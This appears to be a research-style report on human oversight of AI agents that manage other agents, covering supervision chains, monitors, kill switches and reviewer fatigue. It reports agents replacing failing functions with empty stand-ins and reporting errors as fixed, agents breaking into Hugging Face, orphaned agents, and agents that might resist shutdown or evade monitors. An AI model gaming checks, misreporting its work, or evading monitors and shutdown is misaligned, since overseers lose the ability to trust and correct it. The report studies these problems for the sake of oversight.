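# Human oversight of AI systems that manage other AI systems: readable reasoning, reliable shutdown and their limits

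## How AI systems come to manage other AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can find out what the system is doing and can correct or stop it. Overseeing an early chatbot involved one person, who typed a request, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Companies now also use supervision chains, in which AI agents assign, check or report on the work of other AI agents, with people at the top. Those people learn about the lower levels mostly from other AI systems' reports, and the work often moves faster than they can read.

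Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their code and documents themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots into text editors, and from 2025 they had coding agents that could write and edit entire files.

### From one agent to many

An agent is built on a large language model, which on its own can only produce text. Software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into actions, such as editing a file or running a program, and returns the outcome to the model as new text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop, in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats these steps. The study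 does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It also uses a separate term, scaffold, for the software that supplies tools and memory, though "harness" in its wider sense includes the scaffold.

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails a test. The model writes a command to run the test, and the harness runs it and returns an error message. The model then writes a change to one line and a command to rerun the test. Along the way, an action log records which commands the agent ran and which files it changed. The chain of thought is the text the model writes while working towards each action, and it may not give the real reason for the action. This report uses words like "plan" as Reid and colleagues do, for text that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

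Since the model can only propose actions, the harness determines what the agent can do. It can block certain commands or hold an action until a person approves it. A person who must give that approval is called a human in the loop. A human on the loop watches the agent and can intervene, but the agent does not wait for approval. The two roles differ most when the person is busy or asleep, because the work then stops only if it needs that person's approval.

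An agent can manage others once its harness gives it a tool that starts another agent. The first agent's model writes a description of part of its task. The harness then opens a new session of a model, often the same one, gives it the description and connects it to tools. The new agent runs its own loop until it finishes, and the harness returns its last message to the first agent as another observation. A handoff is a message by which one agent passes a task, a result or authority to another.

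The new agent starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), so it works only from the handoff and whatever it can look up. The first agent may see only the new agent's final message, not the steps behind it. The new agent also needs permissions for its task, such as access to a database it has to change. The harness gives it either all of the first agent's permissions or a narrower set. If the new agent's tools include the command for starting agents, it can launch others, adding another level to the chain.

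Speed is an obvious reason to have AI systems manage other AI systems, since many agents can work on parts of a task at once. Another is the need to check the agents' work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to have AI review code too.

### Chains now in use

Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine as a business, and it lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent that served as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the AI manager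 contributed to the improvement, and the losses show that having one did not guarantee good results.

The port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, was a much larger undertaking. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days in May. The old code ran to 535,496 lines, and he estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. He used about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A typical workflow looped through a list of tasks. For each task, one agent did the work, two more looked for faults in the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

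At one stage the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, the faults that keep a program from building. Sixty-four agents, in sixteen loops of four, worked through them in parallel. At the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and in the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes. The port added over a million lines of code.

For most of this time Sumner was a human on the loop. He read the workflows' output for signs of trouble, and when he found any, he had Claude change the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand. He relied on the AI reviewers and an existing test suite with a million checks for confidence in the result. The management layer below him was partly ordinary software, because Claude wrote workflows at his request and those workflows then assigned the tasks.

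Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product. He also used a Claude model that the company had not yet released. Willison (2026), an outsider, searched his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number later than the most recent release on GitHub. This fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code has run on the Rust port since June. It is evidence that the port is in use, but it doesn't show how the agents produced it.

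The numbers are far higher inside Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* has the fullest press account. The figure doesn't show how many of the agents took orders from other agents. The checking is almost entirely automated. A monitor screens every action before it happens; in August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

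Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. "Leads" is AL4 on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the definition of AL4, in which a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and the AI can do most of the work from start to finish. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of the company's AI research was at AL3 or above. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at AL5.

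Mint reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February, while CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March; the rise is steep either way. Anthropic reported the figures itself, using an index built from its own work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risks.

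More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is consistent with a growing role for AI in the research but does not verify the 26% or the number of agents. Readers have limited means of checking METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

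Anthropic and the Bun team are not typical users of agents, and both develop software, the field in which agents are most common. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take with tools through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Reid and colleagues explain that software suits agents because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to do the checking.

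### A payment system and 111 agents

For example, a firm might put one person in charge of rewriting its payment software, which charges customers, issues refunds and pays suppliers. She gives the task to a coordinator agent, which divides it among 10 supervisor agents, one for refunds, one for invoices and so on. Each supervisor directs 10 worker agents, which write and test the code. The chain has 111 agents in total.

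Each worker takes 60 logged actions an hour, such as changing a file or running a test, so the 100 workers together take 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute. This imaginary firm's chain is roughly similar in size to the group of 64 agents that worked on Bun at once, and far smaller than Anthropic's platform.

The coordinator rewords the person's instruction for the supervisors, and each supervisor rewords it again for its workers. Reports from the workers pass back up through the same two steps. Launching the whole chain takes 110 handoffs between agents, 10 from the coordinator and 100 from the supervisors, not counting corrections or repeats.

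### A record and a way to stop

To stay in charge, the person needs a record that shows what each agent did and why, and a way to stop all of them.

When a person oversees one agent, the record is fairly simple. It has one action log and one chain of thought, and she wrote the instruction at the top herself. At 60 actions an hour, she could look at every one. When agents manage other agents, the reason for an action may be in a different agent's record from the action itself. Suppose a coordinator asks for simpler code, a supervisor then tells a worker to remove duplicate checks, and the worker deletes the check that blocks refunds above a certain sum. The worker's record shows an agent following its instructions. To find the mistake, the person has to match records from three levels, and she can do so only if someone kept the handoffs between agents and marked which one led to which.

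Some failures arise from interactions between agents. About two minutes into the main run of the Bun port, one agent ran a command to set aside unsaved changes, another ran the command to restore them, and then an agent reset the files to their last saved state. They were working on the same copy of the code and undoing one another's work. Each command is routine, so a log of any one agent would have shown little wrong. Such conflicts are visible only in a shared, chronological log. Investigators need the same kind of log after more serious incidents, such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

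Agents' reports to their supervisors can also be true but misleading. When Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile, agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had failed. A worker that did this to the refund function in the payment software could correctly report that its errors were gone. Its supervisor might then count the part as finished, and the coordinator might add it to a total, even though the refund function did nothing. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner ended this with a new rule for the reviewing agents, but he had to notice the pattern first. Reid and colleagues list another possible failure, that messages between agents may drift into forms people cannot follow, but do not estimate how often it might occur.

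Stopping a single agent is simple in principle, because once its harness is shut down, the model's text no longer turns into actions. To stop the payment chain, the person has to halt 111 loops, which may be running on several machines. If she sends her order through the coordinator, the supervisors must also pass it on, and if one fails to, its 10 workers will keep changing code. If she shuts down the coordinator from outside, the agents beneath it may become orphaned agents, which keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. She also needs an up-to-date list of what is running, because any agent that can launch others may have started more since she last looked.

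Whether her order reaches every agent also depends on who runs them. The Bun workflows ran on one rented machine, so Sumner had one obvious place to stop them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, and can reach them all, from shared platforms where several organisations deploy agents and none can reach them all. If the payment agents pass a task to agents at the firm's bank, the person can shut down all 111 of her own agents but has to ask the bank to stop its agents.

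## Four views on how people can stay in charge

The person in charge of the payment software cannot read everything her agents do when they take 100 actions a minute. The people who build, study and regulate such systems disagree about what should replace reading. Some want to redesign the agents, and the overseer's job, so that her judgement covers more of what the agents do. Others would give most of the checking to more AI systems. A third group wants an off switch that works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. A fourth would hold back any arrangement that people cannot follow. Many people support parts of more than one approach.

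### Build the system around the human overseer

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more of a job a machine takes over, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is less prepared to step in when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and shortens it to "oversight degrades the overseer".

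Mitchell and colleagues object to how companies build agents today. Developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and leave oversight to the user. While doing her own work, the user also has to judge whether each step is safe, foresee its consequences and answer the agent's requests for permission. The requests come so often that people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Tired reviewers fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a fluent explanation is probably correct. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capability.

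They also warn of a feedback loop that could make the problem worse, though they do not claim to have observed it from end to end. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often count a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve plans that are easy to skim, training may produce more such plans, which the next reviewer will read even less closely.

Most of the remedies make the reviewer think before she approves. A developer could have her write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or hold back related changes until she can judge them together. At high-stakes moments, the software could prompt her to state the assumption behind her approval. Her employer could organize shifts and breaks, have her regularly practice the work without AI, and bar people from overseeing agents whose output they profit from. The employer could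 also plant known errors in the agents' work. At the payment firm, this might be a change that removes the limit on refunds. If the reviewer approves it, she needs a rest or more training.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike software that makes them work harder. They also answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better logs and explanations would help. They agree, but say that a worn-out reviewer will not read those closely either, and that an explanation can be wrong. The third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, which they say assumes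 advances nobody has demonstrated.

All of this depends on whether people with good support can catch important errors in a large supervision chain. If a rested expert with well-designed tools still misses them at 100 actions a minute, she isn't in charge, even if the redesign has improved her working conditions.

### Let AI systems do most of the watching

Anthropic's main internal platform already works largely this way. Supporters of AI-assisted oversight think this is the right direction, as long as humans choose in advance which decisions come to them.

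Their argument also starts from approval fatigue. In replies to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified it as a core weakness. Adding prompts makes the fatigue worse. Microsoft argued in its reply that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. On this approach, human attention is the scarcest resource in the chain, so the firm should reserve it for actions that could do serious harm, are irreversible or involve sensitive data. AI monitors and ordinary software checks handle the rest, and people review some of it in batches.

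Developers have built versions of this into their products. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to ask for confirmation before any action with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer an approval step for straightforward actions and a second mode in which the person takes back control and changes the details. IBM researchers have proposed auxiliary agents that monitor the main agent as it runs, so that people do not have to rely on the main agent's own account of its work.

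At the payment firm, a worker could rerun a test without asking anyone, but a change to the refund limit would wait for the person in charge. If monitors referred one action in a thousand to her, she would have six an hour to judge. The method also scales with the chain, because a firm that doubles its workers can double its monitors, but could not easily double its expert staff.

The person can adjust the boundary as she learns how the agents perform. She might begin by approving every change to the refund code. After some months of good results, she could let the workers make small changes alone, and withdraw that freedom if errors rose. Agents then earn their autonomy through reliable work. For work too difficult for her to judge, researchers propose recursive oversight, such as a debate in which two AI systems criticise each other's answers.

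The approach depends on AI monitors noticing what the person would have wanted to know and reporting it accurately. A monitor built on the same model as the workers may make correlated errors and so overlook the workers' mistakes. In that case, she would learn little about the other 5,994 cases from the six an hour that reach her. Earned autonomy also assumes that good results on past tasks predict good results on new ones, including tasks with higher stakes.

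### Make stopping independent of understanding

Supporters of a kill switch want a way to halt AI systems from outside, even if the systems don't cooperate or no one can explain what they are doing. Similarly, a factory worker who sees smoke can press the emergency stop before anyone knows which part has failed.

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the federal government order them to use it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the sponsors' and supporters' arguments. Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as financial transactions, and that powerful systems can behave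 dangerously or even resist human intervention. His office cites the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, wants people to remain able to stop AI systems "no matter how capable these systems become". A more capable system may be harder to understand, but it need not be harder to disconnect from power or the network, provided that it cannot reach the switch.

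Some supporters expect a kill switch to speed up the use of AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products sooner and enter higher-stakes markets. Moran also wants AI to keep advancing.

Security agencies make a similar recommendation, based on experience with ordinary computer incidents and some recent AI ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the centre wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents at once. It adds that ending the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations should also be able to cut the agents' network access and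 their connection to the model. An agent cannot choose its next action without its model, so cutting that connection could halt every agent that uses it, including any the operator did not know were running.

The NCSC does not want organisations to rely on the safeguards inside a model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them. A kill switch is one of those controls, so Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has recommended running kill switches separately, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

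Suppose the payment firm's refunds climb to ten times their usual level one night. The person in charge does not know which of the 111 agents is responsible, or whether a popular product is faulty. A kill switch lets her halt the whole chain before she reads the logs. The firm loses a few hours of work if the alarm is false, but without a halt the agents would take another 100 actions every minute while she looked for the cause.

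She can use a kill switch without knowing why refunds have risen, but she still has to notice the rise in time for a shutdown to help. The approach also relies on the order reaching every agent and taking effect whatever the agents do, and on the firm being able to repair what they did before they stopped.

### Do not run what people cannot follow

The most cautious official advice comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of their security agencies jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of them, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first asking whether a task needs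 an agent at all, because a firm can sometimes simplify or drop a repetitive process instead. Until standards and testing methods mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The agencies' reasons apply especially to supervision chains. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and may start further agents without the operator seeing it. Their logs are long and repetitive, which makes the important lines hard to find. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and the result is wrong. Investigators struggle to identify which component or design choice caused the error because each agent made only part of the decision. The payment firm's 111 agents would fail the agencies' test because moving customers' money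 is sensitive and not low-risk.

The NCSC, one of the six, put the point more bluntly in a blog post that month. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, quotes its rule that an agent is not ready for use if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" what it does. Under this rule, a firm that could reliably shut down its agents but could not tell what they were doing would have to wait. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds that the centre wants organisations to assign several responsibilities before they deploy an agent, including who monitors it and who can stop it.

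Many AI developers have made a similar argument about their own industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes most of the text. The signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and think that society may need "the option to buy time". They think the world lacks the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask any company to slow down now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

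That wording helped people with different opinions to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but The Decoder found from their published comments that the signatories disagree with one another. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but weak evidence about when they would use it. Amodei has taken the argument further than most. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello, and in September 2026 Amodei published another essay arguing that the industry must pace its progress.

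The case against slowing down is also serious. A strict rule against running what people cannot follow would have ruled out the Bun port, because no person could have read the code as fast as Sumner's agents wrote it. Holding systems back also hurts customers. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. A company or country that slows down alone may also fall behind rivals that carry on. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the Trump administration have argued against a slowdown because it would mean losing useful work and competitive position.

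Supporters of a slowdown largely accept the point about rivals. According to Axios, industry leaders increasingly think that AI may soon need to slow down, but that no company can realistically do so alone. That is why the letter's signatories want international tools, and their plan would fail if important competitors stayed outside it. The security agencies have an easier task, because they advise organisations that use agents. A firm that keeps agents away from its payment software gives up some speed, but it avoids the cost of its own accidents, whatever its competitors do.

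Restraint makes sense if people cannot understand or contain large groups of agents with present methods, and if waiting would produce better methods. If AI monitors and kill switches already work well enough, firms that hold back would give up useful work for little extra safety.

### Where the views combine and where they conflict

A firm could adopt much from all four views. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are cautious, but they recommend giving agents more autonomy in stages and using a second agent to check new tasks against the organisation's rules. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues see a use for "guardian agents" that would watch for signs that a reviewer's attention is failing. The NCSC's August advice combines monitoring and human oversight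 with the ability to shut agents down. The payment firm might start its agents on the layout of invoices, give their overseer proper breaks and an external off switch, and move on to refunds only after several months.

The first difficulty is deciding whether those months were good. Suppose the firm's records show that the person in charge approved 99% of the workers' changes. Someone who believes in earned autonomy would be inclined to relax the checks. Mitchell and colleagues would point out that careful agents and a tired reviewer can both produce this figure. They want independent measures of how well people are reviewing, and planting errors is one way to get them. Firms can therefore manage the disagreement only if they are willing to test their own staff and to keep agents tightly restricted when the staff fail.

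AI monitors also take away the routine cases that a reviewer needs to learn the job. The reviewer at the payment firm would see six odd or dangerous changes an hour and almost no ordinary ones, which is close to the situation Bainbridge warned about. The reviewer could keep her skills by writing some of the code herself, but this would take up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Someone also has to decide which actions are uncertain or important enough to show her. The Five Eyes agencies insist that the system's designers or operators make this decision rather than the AI. This requirement is easy to follow when the rule is "ask before changing the refund limit", but much harder with a rule such as Microsoft's, which covers uncertain actions, because an AI system will usually estimate the uncertainty.

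Kill switches can also disable AI monitors. If the firm's AI workers and monitors use the same model service, cutting the connection halts both, and the person loses the monitors' help just when she has thousands of lines of logs to read. The firm can avoid this by running the monitors on a separate service, but it then needs a separate way to stop them.

The views conflict most sharply over what a reliable kill switch would justify. Beall expects it to lead to agents being used in higher-stakes work, while the security agencies want them kept out of such work until the whole field has matured. The bill's supporters also differ in what they hope for. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, welcomes the bill as a step and says that more work is needed. For the payment firm, the agencies' position is stronger, at least at first. Halting the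 agents does not recover money that has already reached a stranger's bank account, so a switch protects the firm less than it would protect a project like the Bun port, where the engineers could throw away bad code before releasing it.

### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven questions. The first six are mainly about facts.

1. How much agent activity can a person follow? Mitchell and colleagues need the answer to be "much more than now, with better design". If good conditions make little difference, people will have to rely on AI monitors or run fewer agents.

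2. Does an AI system's written reasoning show why it acted? The chain of thought is the most convenient evidence of an agent's reasons, for human reviewers and AI monitors alike. If it is often wrong or incomplete, both have to judge agents mainly by what they do. A kill switch loses the least, since it does not depend on reasons.

3. Can people rely on AI supervisors to report on the systems below them? AI-assisted oversight depends on this more than on anything else. The answer matters to supporters of kill switches as well, because in a large chain the first warning will probably come from another AI system.

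4. Can people reconstruct afterwards what many agents did? Stopping first and investigating later only works if the records allow an investigation. A firm also needs such records to tell whether its agents have earned more autonomy.

5. Do AI agents stop when someone tells them to? If they do so reliably, a firm can pause them in an orderly way and keep unfinished work intact. If they do not, it has to halt them from outside.

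6. Does a shutdown order reach every agent and every effect? An order that misses a few orphaned agents, or comes after the money has gone, gives much less protection than the comparison with a car's brakes suggests.

7. Who should have the power to order a shutdown? Evidence can show what a government or a company is able to do. It cannot settle how far people should trust either of them with a switch that could also cut off a hospital's software or a competitor's product.

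## How much agent activity a person can follow

The payment firm's 100 workers take 6,000 logged actions an hour. If the person in charge spends 30 seconds on each action she checks, enough to read a command and think about what it will change, she can check 120 an hour, or 2% of the total. Checking everything would take 50 reviewers working without a pause, one for every two workers, and the firm would lose much of what it hoped to save by using agents.

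She could check a random sample instead. Suppose six of the 6,000 actions each hour are harmful. A 2% sample has a 98% chance of missing each one, so it has about an 89% chance (0.98 to the sixth power) of missing all six and only about an 11% chance of including at least one. In an eight-hour day, she would come across about one of 48 harmful actions. Over several weeks, sampling can show her how often the agents go wrong, but it will rarely let her stop a particular mistake.

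Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that she recognises every harmful action she looks at and stays equally alert all day.

### Why attention fails before time runs out

Psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues draw on that work to explain how reviewers can miss an error they are looking at. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Experience only partly protects against these mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

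Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, whereas automation bias can affect even the first decision of the day. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless requests expects, usually correctly, that the next one will be harmless too.

She may also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and understanding what it implies. Suppose a worker asks to delete a function that checks refunds. The request is reasonable if another worker moved the check elsewhere an hour ago, and dangerous otherwise. An engineer who had written the code would know whether the check had been moved, but a reviewer who has seen 2% of the actions probably would not, and finding out would take her much longer than 30 seconds.

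Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment, where Claude Code asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

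Testers missed 83% of the commands early on, before they had much chance to tire. Fatigue could explain the later fall in their catch rate from 17% to 5%, but it can't easily explain those early misses, so sending people fewer requests would probably not be enough. If all 50 reviewers at the payment firm performed like these testers, they would look at every action and still let through about five of the six harmful ones each hour.

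Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, an AI check that blocks actions it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and it stopped 89% of them. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so having them check those commands would have added very little protection. However, Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers had no code or money of their own at risk. An expert guarding her firm's payments might do much better, but I would not assume so, because the commands were obvious and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

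The loss of skill that Bainbridge described in 1983 takes longer to develop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes recent randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers with a weaker grasp of the concepts and made them worse at reading and debugging code, and it did not make them significantly more efficient on average.

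Reviewers read and debug code. But these developers were learning something new, and it is less clear how quickly experts lose skills they already have. Working habits are changing. Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week using it, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### How people supervise coding agents in practice

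Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action. Users could turn this off, and many did as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder puts it less favourably, saying that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, but the figures don't show how many problems users missed. Some interruptions also had little to do with safety, as in the 17% of cases where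 the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is a sensible explanation, but the result is that people check less of the work in which mistakes are probably hardest to see.

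The remaining approvals may mean little. In the company's August figures, users approved 97% of requests for permission. That could be because the agents behaved well, but other user behaviour suggests that people approve out of habit. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or chosen not to be asked again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

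Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

New sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans now use the automated check by default, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way. He runs three or four sessions at once, far fewer than 111 agents, and checks on them when he needs to, but he reviews each item himself when the work touches other teams.

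### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

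The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

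The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have done as much careful review as before, and the additional pull requests were approved without comment or bypassed human reviewers. If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period, the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

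The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which might mean that the automated reviewers worked. He and his colleagues are cautious about this, since their measures would miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, did not limit spending on it, and did not assign the tools to developers at random.

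Reviewers do scrutinize AI-written code. At this company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those written by people. These agent-written pull requests merged faster, however, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. Reviewers at this company therefore lacked time more than willingness to look at the code.

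Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where developers produced more code and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for accounts in fleets of automated agents. Comments per line is a crude measure of how closely people review code, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add.

AI can help people review work, but checking the AI's output also takes time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But 89% also checked whether AI comments on the code were valid. Heavy workloads may have led developers to adopt AI review, but the survey doesn't show that it solves the problem of volume.

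### Making better use of a reviewer

In theory, sorting actions by risk gives the largest gain. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its February study were irreversible. At that rate, the payment firm would have 48 irreversible actions an hour, and the person in charge could spend 75 seconds reviewing each one.

Claude made that estimate, though, and it covers all kinds of work. Payment software probably has a higher share of actions that nobody can undo. Some actions are reversible only for a while. A worker can restore a deleted refund limit in seconds, but cannot recover the money that customers received in the meantime. If the sorting rule classifies a dangerous action as safe, the reviewer never sees it. A firm can make more actions safe by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot touch live systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude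 Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A limit on the reviewer's load would tie the agents' speed to hers. The harness would count the changes waiting for her and stop giving workers new tasks once the queue reached a set length. Reid and colleagues worry about oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene; with a load limit, work would be delayed instead. How much the limit slows the agents depends on how well the sorting works. She can keep up with two workers if every action needs 30 seconds of her time, and with all 100 if only one action in 50 does.

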